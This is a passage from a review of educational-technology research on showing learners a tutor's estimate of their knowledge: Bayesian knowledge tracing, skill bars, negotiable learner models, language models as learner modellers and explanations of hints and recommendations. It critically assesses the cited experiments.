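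Some of the resistance to questions may be reasonable. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, interviewed four Chinese junior-high students, who objected to long series of questions they could not skip when they were short of time. They then built a tutor that gives quick access to the final answer, with explanations and follow-up questions attached to individual steps, and followed 12 students who used it for 12 days. Students often looked at the answer first to see whether and where they had gone wrong, and then decided which steps to focus on. A student who compares the answer with her own attempt is monitoring her work, although much of the earlier research on tutoring systems would have classed looking at the answer first as misuse. A tutor that requires her to answer "What's your approach?" before it shows her anything may get in her way.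 If she has made no attempt of her own, however, looking at the answer first is answer offloading.

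## Showing learners the tutor's estimate of what they know

Asking a learner whether she understands brackets does little good if she is wrong and never finds out. A tutor that has recorded her work for weeks, including mistakes she may have forgotten, can show her its estimate of what she knows. Developers were building such displays by the mid-1990s. *Open learner models and learning analytics dashboards* (Bodily, Kay and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 107 of them. Developers had evaluated about three-quarters in some way, but that figure includes opinion surveys and usability tests. Experiments on whether learners come to judge their own knowledge more accurately are much rarer.

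### How the tutor makes the estimate

The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. It treats each skill as either known or unknown. The tutor can't observe which, so it uses the learner's right and wrong steps to estimate the probability that they know the skill.

The tutor uses four settings to estimate from a learner's steps whether she knows a skill. For expanding brackets, the chance that she knew the skill before she started (the prior) might be 0.4. In this example, a learner who knows the skill still gets a step wrong with probability 0.1 (the slip rate), and one who doesn't know it gets a step right with probability 0.2 (the guess rate). The chance of learning the skill during one step (the learning rate) is 0.1. Designers usually estimate these settings from earlier students' records.

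Of 100 such learners taking one step each, 40 would know the skill, and 36 of those would get the step right while four slipped. The other 60 wouldn't know it, but 12 of them would get the step right anyway. That makes 48 right answers, 36 of them from learners who know the skill, so a right step raises the estimate from 0.4 to 36/48, or 0.75. The step may also have taught the skill to a learner who lacked it, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the remaining gap, to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

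In general, if p is the estimate before the step and q the estimate in the light of the answer:

- after a right step, q = p(1 − slip) / [p(1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess];
- after a wrong step, q = p × slip / [p × slip + (1 − p)(1 − guess)];
- in both cases, the new estimate is q + (1 − q) × learning rate.

| Steps so far | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.775 |
| Right, right | 0.945 |
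| Right, right, right | 0.989 |
| Wrong | 0.169 |
| Right, wrong | 0.371 |
| Wrong, right | 0.530 |

A single right step almost doubles the estimate, and three in a row are enough for the tutor to count a skill as mastered if the threshold is 0.95. The order of right and wrong steps also matters. A right step followed by a wrong one leaves the estimate slightly below its starting value, while a wrong step followed by a right one leaves it at 0.53, because the learner may have learned something since her mistake.

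All these figures depend on the settings. If the steps were true-or-false questions, with a guess rate of 0.5, the first right answer would raise the estimate only to 0.59. The basic rule also has no term for forgetting, so a learner's estimate is the same after the summer holidays as before. Someone also has to decide how to score a step completed with a hint. The algebra learner wrote 3x − 6 only after reading that the 3 multiplies everything inside the brackets. If the tutor counts that as an ordinary right step, her estimate rises to 0.775 even though she needed the hint.

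### From a probability to a bar

Corbett and Anderson's method runs inside the Cognitive Tutor, an intelligent tutoring system from Carnegie Mellon University that many American schools use for mathematics. The tutor displays the method's probabilities as a "skillometer", a list of skills with a bar beside each. Each bar grows as the student works and turns gold when she has mastered the skill. The bars also show her how close she is to finishing a section.

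If the bar for expanding brackets stands at 55%, the tutor estimates a 55% chance that she has the skill. She could easily take it to mean that she knows about half of the skill, but the model treats a skill as all or nothing. She could also take it as her chance of getting the next question right. That is closer, but with the settings above, that chance is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 58.5%.

Similar-looking bars can come from different calculations. SQL-Tutor, which teaches the database language SQL, checks students' work against hundreds of rules. According to Bull and Kay, its display condenses the results into six bars. The green part of each bar shows material the student has handled correctly, the red part shows material she has got wrong, and the white part shows material she hasn't reached. In this display, a half-filled bar does mean she is halfway through. In Bodily and colleagues'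 review, only 37% of the models came with a description of a method more complex than adding up scores.

Most of these displays are view-only. Thomson and Mitrovic (2010), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, distinguish such inspectable models from editable ones, which learners can change freely, and negotiable ones, where learners must back up an objection before the software changes its estimate. In the 2018 review, 39% of the models accepted some learner input.

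### What students did with their bars

In *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model*, Long and Aleven (2011) surveyed 47 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school near Pittsburgh, all of whom had spent at least three years in Cognitive Tutor classes. Of these students, 28 reported looking at the skillometer after every problem, and nine more reported looking several times a session.

Long and Aleven used the tutor's records to pick two skills for each of 35 students, a strong one with an estimate above 0.6 and a weak one with an estimate below 0.4. The students, who were not logged in and so couldn't see the bars, rated their mastery of each skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.97 for the strong skill and 5.16 for the weak one, a difference well within chance. Twenty-four students said they were good at the strong skill and 25 said they were good at the weak one. Nearly equal numbers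 wanted more practice at each. After three years of seeing the bars, these students could not tell without them which skill was weaker.

Another possible explanation is that many of the students didn't know what they were rating. The survey used the same short skill names as the skillometer, and the students' teacher said that some of the names confused even her. Only eight students could give an example of a problem that needed the strong skill, and only nine could do so for the weak one. This would excuse their self-assessment, but it would also mean that they had been watching bars whose labels they didn't understand.

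Five students, all boys, volunteered for interviews. They said that seeing the bars grow made them want to carry on. They also relied heavily on the bars to decide what they knew and what they still had to learn, and Long and Aleven found little sign that the students assessed themselves. Their teacher thought that students were "just concerned with getting their bars yellow". Three of the five wrongly believed that the bars kept falling with each further level of hint they asked for, which would give them a reason not to ask for help they needed. Five volunteers and one teacher are thin evidence, but they clearly described students deferring to the bars.

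Bull and Kay had suggested that learners would reflect when they disagreed with a display, but the survey did not support this. Of the 30 students who said they sometimes disagreed with the bars, 19 (63%) said they reflected on what they had learned at the end of each section, compared with 13 (76%) of the 17 who did not disagree. The difference runs against the hypothesis, though it could easily be due to chance. The test was also weak because it compared two general yes-or-no answers, and a student who doesn't habitually reflect may still think hard about a bar she disagrees with. The skillometer also gave students who disagreed no way to object or ask for the evidence.

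### Rating oneself before the bars move

Long and Aleven concluded that it might be better to have students assess their skills before looking at the bars. *Supporting Students’ Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model* (2013) describes how they built this into a tutor for linear equations. The equations came in five levels, from x + 5 = 7 up to 2(x + 1) + 1 = 5. After each problem, the student rated from 1 to 7 how well she could solve equations at that level, said whether she had mastered its skills, and picked the skill she had mastered least. A button for viewing the bars appeared only after she had done this. The bars stayed at their positions from before the problem for one second, then moved, with a black line marking the old position. The movement served as feedback on the ratings she had just given.

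Long and Aleven randomly assigned 62 seventh graders to four versions of the tutor, which differed in whether they included the display and whether students could choose the level of the next problem. The students used the tutor for five 41-minute class periods. The analysis covers the 56 who finished all five levels. Students with the display scored significantly higher overall on the test afterwards. Their advantage was significant on the 12 true-or-false questions about concepts, but not on the seven equations. Choosing the level made no significant difference.

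The pretest scores make this result look weaker. The table gives the plain average of the two groups with the display and of the two without it, as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Part of the test | Display, before | Display, after | No display, before | No display, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 50% | 70% | 42% | 63% |
| Concepts | 48% | 53% | 41% | 41% |

Students with the display started somewhat ahead, though not significantly, and the comparison that favoured them used only final scores. Both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on equations, which the tutor taught. On concepts, students with the display gained about five points and the others gained nothing. Students with the display needed less help during practice, counting hints and wrong attempts together.

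The students also rated how well they could solve each test equation before trying it. The display had no significant effect on the absolute accuracy of these ratings, which Long and Aleven measured as the squared gap between confidence and score. The ratings were fairly accurate even before students used the tutor, perhaps because equations that look harder, such as those with brackets, usually are harder than ones like x + 5 = 7. This initial accuracy left little room for improvement. It also makes the task a poor test of the display, which should matter most when learners can't judge a problem's difficulty by looking at it.

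Every student who saw the bars also had to rate herself, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The higher test scores might have come entirely from the ratings, in which case they would be evidence that metacognitive prompts help, but not that transparency does. A version with the same three questions and no bars would have shown whether the ratings alone raised scores.

Long and Aleven later ran a larger experiment and published it with the first in 2017. Together, the two experiments included 302 students in grades 7 and 8. In the larger one, neither the display nor a say in choosing problems had the predicted overall effect. The display helped only students who shared the choice of problems with the tutor. These students learned significantly more than those who had the same choice but no display.

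This fits the keyword experiment by Thiede and colleagues, in which better judgements improved learning by helping students choose what to reread. If the tutor chooses every problem, a student who discovers that brackets are her weak point can do little about it. But the two experiments had conflicting results. In the smaller one, students who saw the display scored higher whether or not they chose their problems. In the larger one, the link between the display and higher scores depended on whether they chose. The idea that learners benefit from the display only when they can use it to make a decision is therefore still a good hypothesis that needs a direct test.

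### Displays in other tutors

In *Evaluating the effect of open student models on self-assessment*, Mitrovic and Martin (2007) studied a version of SQL-Tutor that showed students bars representing its estimate of their knowledge, either when they asked or when they were selecting a new problem. Less able students who could see their bars did significantly better than students of similar ability who couldn't, and the display seemed to help students learn to select better problems. Weaker students may have more to gain because they tend to judge their own knowledge less accurately. However, an earlier comparison by Hartley and Mitrovic found no significant effect on learning.

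Long and Aleven report that in an experiment published by Ivon Arroyo and colleagues in 2007, students who saw simple statistics about their recent performance along with study tips learned more and were more engaged than students who saw neither. Tips alone had no effect. General study advice may need to be tied to a fact about the learner's own work to help. But this comparison doesn't show what the statistics would have done without the tips, so it doesn't support dropping the tips to save screen space.

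A display can also change behaviour without improving learning. Walonoski and Heffernan showed students a graph of their own actions that made it easy to spot attempts to "game" the tutor by getting through problems without working on them. Gaming fell, but students did not learn significantly more. They may have gamed less because they thought about what they were doing, or because the graph embarrassed them.

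A display can also show the learner's confidence next to her performance. In *Visualising alignment to support students' judgment of confidence in open learner models*, Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and colleagues (2020) tried this with OLMlets, a quiz system at the University of Birmingham. OLMlets fills each bar from the last five answers on a topic, giving newer ones more weight, rather than using knowledge tracing. Students in a second-year Java programming course answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure". One group saw only how well they had performed. The other saw bars that grew fainter the more their confidence differed from their performance, and could split each bar into one for knowledge and one for confidence. A student who had got her last five answers right while doubting several of them might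 see a full knowledge bar above a confidence bar at 57%.

Thirty-two students used the system enough to be included in the analysis. On the first set of 25 questions, students who saw only their performance were overconfident, with an average bias of +0.11, while those who also saw their confidence had a bias of −0.04. On the second set, a week later, the two groups were almost identical, at −0.02 and −0.03. Both groups had rated their confidence throughout, so practice in rating seems to have reduced overconfidence as the display did, but more slowly.

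However, a low bias does not necessarily mean good judgement. One student with the double display had a bias of 0.01, close to perfect, but said they were afraid of being "very sure" and wrong, and added, "I went for the middle ones most of the time." The study did not report whether confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The median score of weaker students rose by 16 percentage points both with the double display (from 58% to 74%) and without it (from 52% to 68%), although Al-Shanfari and colleagues conclude that the double display helped these students perform better.

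### Letting learners correct the estimate

If a learner knows something that the tutor doesn't, the simplest remedy is to let her change the estimate. Thomson and Mitrovic object that students often over- or underestimate their knowledge, so an editable model would contain their errors. How serious this is may depend on what students have to report. Iyengar (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery*, studied first-year students who recorded their progress through sixty programming tasks and then had to show in an oral examination that they could do them. Of the 11,093 tasks that students reported, they demonstrated 10,885, or 98.1%.

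The 98.1% figure is far better than the ratings of Long and Aleven's students would suggest. But "I have done task 14" is a much more definite claim than "my mastery of this skill is 5 out of 7", and students who expect an examiner to check a claim have good reason not to exaggerate. The figure also covers only tasks that students reported, so it would be just as high if many of them had failed to report tasks they could do.

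Negotiable models still let the learner object to the tutor's estimate, but they add a check. Mr Collins, a 1990s system that taught pronoun placement in European Portuguese, recorded the learner's confidence and its own estimate for each rule on the same four-point scale. If the two ratings differed by more than one point, a dialogue began. The learner could change her own rating, ask the system to justify its estimate, or challenge the estimate and answer a question to support her case. When asked for a justification, the system might show her last five attempts.

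Thomson and Mitrovic built a version for EER-Tutor, which teaches database design. A student who thinks a bar is too low clicks on it and gets a question about that concept. A right answer raises the bar by one percentage point, and running out of attempts lowers it by one. She can turn red into green this way, but she can fill in the white part only by solving design problems. A student whose bar is 20 points too low needs 20 right answers to correct it, so the procedure works better as extra practice than as a way to correct the estimate. In a trial that did not measure learning, eleven postgraduates used it for 42 minutes on average and rated it 3.9 out of 5 for helping them learn. Three of them had helped to develop earlier versions of the tutor.

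The most encouraging experiment is Kerly and Bull's test of CALMsystem with 25 British primary-school children aged 10 and 11. The children answered science questions and rated their own knowledge, and the screen showed their ratings beside the system's. Some children could also discuss and negotiate any differences with a chatbot. According to Bull and Kay, self-assessment became significantly more accurate over two sessions even for children who could only view the system's ratings, and it improved significantly more for those who could also negotiate them.

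Unlike the equation tutor's results, this is direct evidence that a display can improve self-assessment. The experiment was small, though, and both groups rated themselves throughout. The improvement may also reflect copying. Al-Shanfari and colleagues describe it as a smaller discrepancy between the children's confidence and their performance, but the system displayed its estimate of that performance, so a child could have closed the gap just by copying the rating next to hers.

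### When the estimate is wrong

None of these experiments deliberately showed learners a wrong estimate, so any account of its effects is partly guesswork. The direction of the error probably matters a great deal. Suppose the algebra learner gets three brackets right by following hints, and the tutor scores them as ordinary right steps. The tutor's estimate of her knowledge is now 0.989. The bar turns gold, the tutor stops setting brackets, and she has good reason to stop thinking about them. Her own doubts are the only remaining check on the estimate, and the students Long and Aleven interviewed seldom consulted their own doubts.

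A bar that is too low does less damage. It annoys the learner and wastes her time, but the tutor then sets more problems on brackets, and her right answers raise the estimate again.

Negotiation mainly helps when the tutor's estimate is too low, which is the less harmful error. Learners have a motive to object to a bar they think is too low, but correcting one that is too high means arguing for more work. Bull and Kay mention that learners can use negotiation to report having forgotten something since the last session, so the software can allow for it. But all five students in the interviews said they would be upset if the Cognitive Tutor held them back once every bar was full.

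Showing the evidence behind the bar could help with errors in both directions. Bull and Kay describe SIV, a display for a university course in interface design, which drew partly on marks and partly on how long students had spent on each slide of a recorded lecture. The display listed the sources and their reliability, and students differed in which they trusted. A student who had left the recording running while she made lunch would know to ignore that time, which the tutor would count as evidence of study. Learners could also set how high an estimate had to be, say 60% or 80%, before the display treated a concept as known.

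This takes more effort than glancing at a bar. In Long and Aleven's survey, 15 of the 47 students already thought that the bars did not accurately describe what they knew. Long and Aleven assumed that the tutor's estimates were accurate because so much research had gone into them. That assumption is reasonable for the average student, but when one student disagrees with the tutor's estimate of a particular skill, either could be wrong. If a study counts every such disagreement as the student's error, she will score better by deferring to the tutor.

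### Can a language model keep the estimate?

If a tutor built on a language model has no separate learner model, its developers could ask it to estimate the learner's knowledge from the transcript, and the bar on the screen would look just as authoritative. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of such estimates in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*. They used about 450,000 answers from nearly 8,000 students on ASSISTments, an American platform for school mathematics. The task was to predict from a student's earlier answers whether the next one would be right.

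They compared Llama 3 8B, a small openly available language model, with deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the Bayesian method's four settings with a neural network trained on sequences of student answers. Here they used AUC to measure how well the software's probabilities, rather than a learner's confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones. They also checked how often each model's estimate for a skill moved the wrong way, falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one, and how far it moved on average between attempts.

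| Model | AUC | Moves in the wrong direction | Average size of a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 50% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained further on the same data | 0.77 | 45% | 0.29 |

Before further training, the language model's estimates moved in the right direction about as often as expected by chance. Further training improved its predictions, but the estimates became erratic. For one student, the estimate for multiplying and dividing integers dropped to 50% after a right answer, then rose back to 85% after another. Showing learners a bar that moved like this would be worse than showing none, because they would look for reasons for changes that had none. The further training took 198 hours on powerful hardware, while the specialised network took 51 seconds on a modest chip.

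The specialised network's results give reason for caution about showing its estimates to learners. 41% of its updates went the wrong way, although Hooshyar and colleagues call them stable and directionally correct. Some of these updates may be sensible, since the network also takes account of work on other skills, but the learner would still see her bar fall after a right answer. This never happens with Bayesian knowledge tracing at the settings used earlier. Even with a high AUC, every estimate could be 20 points too high.

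The experiment isn't enough to judge language models in general. Llama 3 8B is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. It received only quiz numbers, skill names and whether each answer was right, and had to reply with a 0 or a 1. A language model tutoring the algebra learner in conversation has her working, 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, and can recognise the forgotten multiplication in it, which a record of "wrong" does not contain. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which larger models, including GPT-4, predicted the next answer as well as deep knowledge tracing when given fuller text. That work did not test whether the estimates stayed coherent over a long sequence of answers, which a bar on the screen would require.

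For now, Hooshyar and colleagues recommend that a dedicated learner model keep the estimates and that the language model use them to write explanations and practice problems. In one such system, by Scarlatos and colleagues, a language model labels what happens in a tutoring dialogue and a separate model does the knowledge tracing. If a learner asks such a tutor why her bar has fallen, the reply will come from a model that did not calculate the bar. The reply can be accurate only if the developers give that model the evidence behind the number as well as the number itself.

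## Explaining why the tutor gave a hint or chose an exercise

A skill bar can show the algebra learner that she is weak at brackets, but a hint explanation can show her what she does wrong. For example, "You left a term unmultiplied in three of your last four brackets" describes a habit she may not have noticed, and she can check it against her work on those four brackets. Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has run a series of experiments on such explanations, all with one tutor for university students.

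### One hint and its explanation

The tutor, called the Adaptive CSP applet, teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which involve choosing values for several variables without breaking any rule. Suppose lessons A and B can each start at 9, 10 or 11, and A has to start before B. Lesson A can't start at 11, because B would have no later slot, and B can't start at 9. The algorithm removes impossible values like these, one rule at a time, and splits the problem into separate cases if several values remain. Students watch the algorithm work on a diagram and can go through it in small steps, click on a rule to apply it, let the program run by itself, or reset the diagram.

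Exploring a diagram produces few right or wrong answers, so the tutor judges students by how they use the buttons. *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam, Riegel and Conati, 2019) describes how the developers used records of 110 earlier students who had worked with the program without hints and taken a test before and after. Software sorted these students into two groups that behaved differently and learned different amounts, then found four behaviours typical of the higher-learning group and fifteen typical of the lower-learning group. For instance, pausing after clicking on a rule is typical of higher learners, and resetting often is typical of lower learners. Behaviours that separate the groups better have larger weights.

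After every action, the tutor adds up the weights of the patterns that the student matches in each group and divides by the group's total weight. In the published example, the student matches none of the higher-learning patterns (0 out of 376) and five of the lower-learning ones (432 out of 1,383, or 0.31). Since the second score is higher, the tutor classifies her as a lower learner for the time being and chooses a hint. It scores each possible hint by adding up the weights of the matched patterns that involve the behaviour it addresses. Resetting scores 98 (40 + 21 + 19 + 18) and running the program automatically scores 87, so she gets a hint that she has reset the diagram too often. If she hasn't changed her behaviour 40 actions later, the tutor can repeat the advice more forcefully.

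A button below the hint opens up to six pages of explanation.

| Question at the top of the page | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Why this hint? | Her actions suggest that she could be learning more effectively, and she has used Reset four times |
| Why "lower learning"? | She matches five patterns from the lower group and none from the higher |
| Why these patterns? | They come from earlier students who learned more or less |
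| How did the tutor compute the score? | 0/376 against 432/1,383 |
| How did it choose the hint? | Resetting came top of the list, with 98 |
| How did it rank the hint? | The four weights that add up to 98 |

These are the numbers the tutor actually used, so the explanation is faithful to the software, but it can still mislead. The tutor labelled the student "lower learning" because she matched nothing in the other group, though she matched less than a third of the lower group's weight, so the label is less certain than it sounds. The patterns are also only correlations. Earlier students may have reset the diagram often because they were lost, in which case telling someone to reset less would not address their confusion. Overall, the advice does seem to help. In an earlier experiment with 19 students in each group, those who received hints learned more than those who didn't, and followed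 about 73% of the hints.

### What students wanted to know

Before their group wrote any explanations, Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, asked students what explanations they wanted. Nine students used the tutor with an "explain hint" button, which opened a form where they could ask why the tutor had given the hint, ask how it had chosen the hint, request something else, or decline an explanation. One student received no hints, and the other eight filled in the form for 51% of theirs. Students chose "why" in 47% of the responses and "how" in 30%, though only five of the eight could explain the difference between the two. They asked "why" mostly in the first half of the session and declined explanations more often as it went on.

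Students mainly wanted explanations when they were curious or disagreed with a hint. One suggested that a fast learner who got a hint to slow down could read the reason and decide it didn't apply. That learner would be checking the tutor's judgement against their own, which is what advocates of transparency hope for. But the example was hypothetical, and three of the eight students said they had never needed an explanation.

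### Hints with and without explanations

In the first trial of the six pages, 17 of 43 students never saw a hint because the tutor judged that they were learning well enough. Putnam and colleagues measured learning as a share of the improvement possible for each student, so someone who goes from 10 to 15 on a test out of 20 gains 50%. The students who saw no hints gained 56% on average, and the 26 who received hints gained 46%. This offers some support for the tutor's judgement, though the trial had no comparison group without explanations.

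That comparison was part of a larger experiment with 72 students, reported in *Toward personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021). Some students could open explanations, and others got only hints. Of the 30 who received hints and could open explanations, 24 did so at least once. Eye-tracking showed that these 24 looked at the explanation pages for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, though one student averaged less than a second and another 140 seconds. Nobody opened the page on how the tutor ranks its hints.

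The 24 students whose hints came with explanation pages gained 49%, compared with 45% for the 17 who got hints alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students with explanations rated the hints as more helpful, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again. But they did not rate their understanding of why the hints had appeared significantly higher, even though the pages were written to explain this.

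Even the better ratings may be partly due to which students were left in the comparison. Conati and colleagues excluded the six students who never opened an explanation, reasoning that pages they hadn't seen could not have affected them. But three of the six said they had no use for the hints. The control group probably included similar students, whose low ratings would have stayed in the comparison.

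The explanations seemed to suit some students better than others. Students low in conscientiousness, the trait of being diligent and organised, tended to learn more with explanations, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less with them. Good readers found the hints less confusing when they came with explanations, but weaker readers found them more confusing, probably because of the amount of text. However, Conati and colleagues tested a series of traits one at a time, so the link between conscientiousness and learning (p = 0.035) could easily have arisen by chance.

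### Opening the explanation automatically

Students who were low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy demanding thinking, paid less attention to the explanations. A student low in both traits might therefore benefit from explanations but rarely read them. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited 39 such students. In the personalised version, the first page of the explanation opened with the hint. If a student closed it within 27 seconds, a box described the value of reading on and asked whether the student was sure. The control group had the original button. Three students in the personalised group received no hints, which left 20 to compare with 16 controls.

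Only seven of the controls opened an explanation, and three went past the first page, compared with 14 of the 20 in the other group. That group looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, against 7 seconds for the controls, and rated their general understanding of the hints higher. They also gained 70% on the test, while the controls gained 20%.

That difference corresponds to an effect size of 2.88, about seven times the average that Guo found for metacognitive prompts. An effect this large from a few paragraphs about button use needs replication before anyone relies on it. The control group also gained less than half as much as students in the 2021 experiment who received no explanations, although that experiment did not select students for low diligence.

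If the effect is real, the content of the explanations may not be the cause. The window covered part of the problem, which forced students to stop, and several of the tutor's hints recommend spending longer thinking after an action. A window with unrelated text might have slowed students down too. The confirmation box seems to have contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it. Bahel and colleagues did find that students who looked at explanations for longer tended to learn more, but two of the three controls who went past the first page spent exceptionally long on the later pages and learned very little.

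Opening the page automatically also removes the student's decision to open it. A student who clicks on "why?" has noticed that she doesn't understand the hint or disagrees with it, which is an act of monitoring. A further study in Bahel's (2024) master's thesis, *Personalizing explanations of AI hints based on user characteristics*, was meant to test whether students turn to explanations when a hint confuses them. No student reported being confused, so the question remains open.

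A much shorter explanation may be enough. Bahel and colleagues describe an experiment by John Wesley Hostetter and colleagues (2023) with a probability tutor that suggested whether students should solve each problem alone, solve it with the tutor, or watch the tutor solve it. The tutor explained in one sentence why the suggestion was worth following, worded differently for students who wanted to learn and those who wanted to finish quickly. Students learned more with these tailored sentences. But the sentences gave the benefit of following the suggestion, so they may have worked by persuading students rather than by showing them anything about their own understanding.

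### Reasons for choosing an exercise

A learner can usually turn down a recommended exercise, so the reason for it could help her plan. *EXAIT* (Ogata, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Japanese schools that recommends mathematics questions using Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method behind the Cognitive Tutor's bars. It avoids questions that the student is very likely or very unlikely to get right. The reason it displays depends on the question's guess and slip rates, which the system calculates from all students' answers. A high slip rate, for example, means that students often get the question wrong even when they know the skill. Such a reason is mainly about the question, so the learner finds out little about herself.

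Kyosuke Takami and colleagues tested these reasons in high-school classes in 2022. According to Ogata and colleagues, students clicked on recommended questions more often when the questions came with a reason. The students also found the recommendations more convincing and trusted the system more. The developers expected the extra clicks to lead to more practice and better results, but the test measured only clicks and opinions.

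Jeroen Ooge and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test of trust with 37 adolescents in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*. Some saw real explanations for recommended mathematics exercises, some saw placebo explanations with no real information, and some saw none. The placebo is valuable because any explanation, whatever it contains, can make software look more considerate. Real explanations raised trust when the questionnaire covered several aspects of it, such as the platform's competence and honesty, but not when the adolescents were asked about trust directly.

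An explanation can also persuade students without giving the software's actual reason. Ogata and colleagues separate explanations that describe how a system reached its recommendation from "post-hoc" explanations, which developers add afterwards. In *What's more important when developing math recommender systems*, Dai, Flanagan and Ogata (2026) give the example of telling students how many others have attempted an exercise, which may work on those sensitive to peer pressure. This might get a student to do the exercise, but she would learn nothing from it about what she knows.

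Their own sample explanation is far more informative. The system recommends plotting an inequality whose boundary is a parabola and estimates that the student has a 20% chance of success. It rates her understanding of inequalities at 0.28 and of parabolas at 0.18. The inequalities figure comes from two earlier questions, one she got wrong and one she got right on her second attempt. Those count as 0 and 0.5, so an average of 0.28 means that the second question had slightly more weight. A student who remembers misreading the first question has grounds to disagree with that figure.

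The easiest method to explain was also the least accurate. Dai and colleagues tested it alongside matrix factorization on 27,431 attempts by 270 high-school students. Matrix factorization describes each student and question with a few numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known answers. These numbers have no names, and according to the sample explanation for this method, the system cannot identify what they stand for.

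| Method | AUC | Typical error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Named concepts with matrix factorization | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An error of 0.51 is worse than the error from predicting 0.5 for every student and question, which could not exceed 0.5. The student above would be reading a clear, accurate explanation of a nearly useless number. She might catch the mistake because she can see the evidence, or she might accept the 20% because the reasoning is so easy to follow.

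Using made-up answer histories, Dai and colleagues also asked 18 people with university degrees to rate the explanations. They excluded six who had read no more than the first two statements about each method. The other twelve rated how well they understood the system, how useful it would be for learning mathematics and whether they would use it. The explanations they understood best were not consistently the ones they found most useful. The six exclusions may be just as informative for designers, because schoolchildren will stop reading too, and a child who stops after two statements learns only that the system expects her to find the question hard.

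### Reasons for a grade or a rating

In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) tested how explaining a grade affects students' trust in the grading. In an online course, students graded one another and an algorithm adjusted the results. Some students saw only their final grade, some also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and some saw the explanation together with the underlying grades and figures. Students who got a lower grade than they expected disagreed with the grader about their work. They trusted the grading less unless they saw the explanation without the underlying grades and figures. For students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information did not affect their trust.

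These results suggest that people look for reasons mainly when a judgment surprises them, much as Putnam and Conati's students did. But greater trust is good only if the grade is right. Kizilcec used students' expectations to identify who was disappointed, and did not test whether the explanation helped them predict their next grade more accurately.

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explanations in Active Video Watching* (Lumapas, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2025), software engineering students wrote comments while watching videos about empathy, and software rated each comment by sorting it into one of five categories. The lowest categories are for comments that only agree with the video or repeat it, and the highest are for those that reflect on the student's own experience or plan an improvement. Students whose comments received a low rating could open an explanation that gave the reason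 for the rating, advice on improving the comment, and an example of a better one.

About 45 students at a university in New Zealand had these explanations, and 54 at a university in the Philippines did not. Students in both groups wrote about 11 comments each, but the New Zealand students averaged 10.4 high-quality comments and the Philippine students 5.8. The New Zealand students' scores for listing concepts related to empathy in one minute rose from 7.8 to 11.3 points, while the Philippine students' scores stayed at about 9.

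The two groups differed in country, university and course as well as in explanations. Students in New Zealand who wrote the fewest good comments opened explanations fewer than two times on average, yet wrote more than twice as many good comments as the corresponding students in the Philippines (6.4 compared with 3.0). Perhaps one explanation is enough to learn what the software rewards, or perhaps the New Zealand students would have written better comments anyway.

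### Does the reason work as feedback on habits?

One of the New Zealand students noticed that they had often just written that they agreed with the video, and said the explanations made them realise it would be better to reflect on their own experience. A reason such as "you skipped this step three times" should prompt the same kind of realisation. It is metacognitive feedback that the learner can check against her memory or her written work. A label such as "lower learning" is riskier because she can't check it and may take it as a judgement of her ability, even though Conati's tutor presents it as temporary.

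However, the student had also read advice and a model comment, which could have improved the next comment without giving any insight into past ones. None of these experiments separates the two effects. Conati and colleagues came closest, since both of their groups received the same advice and only one could read the reasons for it. But some hints, such as the one about resetting, already described the student's habit, so the control group got feedback on its habits too. The explanations added a count, a classification and an account of the calculations. The groups' similar test scores suggest that these additions taught students little, but do not show whether the feedback on habits helped. Arroyo's experiment is more encouraging, because study tips helped only when they came with statistics about the student's own work.

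None of these experiments tested whether students became better at judging their own understanding, either. They measured trust, satisfaction, clicks, attention and test scores, and any questions about understanding concerned the hint or the system. In *Teaching the Transparent Machine*, a review of research on explainable AI in education, Chowdhury and Rahman (2026) found the same gap. They report that most explanations of this kind are for researchers and staff, and that experiments have only begun to explore how explanations affect students' metacognition.

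Research on newer AI assistants does not yet fill this gap. In *Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (2026), Chen randomly assigned 72 students to learn the programming language R with no AI, with an assistant that gave short answers, or with one that also gave its reasoning step by step. In preliminary results, the last group showed better conceptual understanding. But the steps explained only why the code was right and did not explain why the student needed help at that moment.

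A tutor built on a language model should take a count such as "three times" from a log, just as it should take the estimate behind a skill bar from a separate learner model. If the language model counts skipped steps from a long conversation, it may get the number wrong, and the learner might then try to correct a habit she doesn't have.

An experiment could separate the effect of feedback on students' habits from the effect of the advice itself by giving every student the same advice, such as "Substitute your answer back into the equation." One group would get only this advice. A second would also read that students who do this catch more mistakes, and a third would read how often they had skipped the check. If only the third group kept checking after the hints stopped, and could tell on an unaided test which of their answers were wrong, then the feedback on their habits would explain the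 improvement.

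## Showing the tutor's reasoning about the problem

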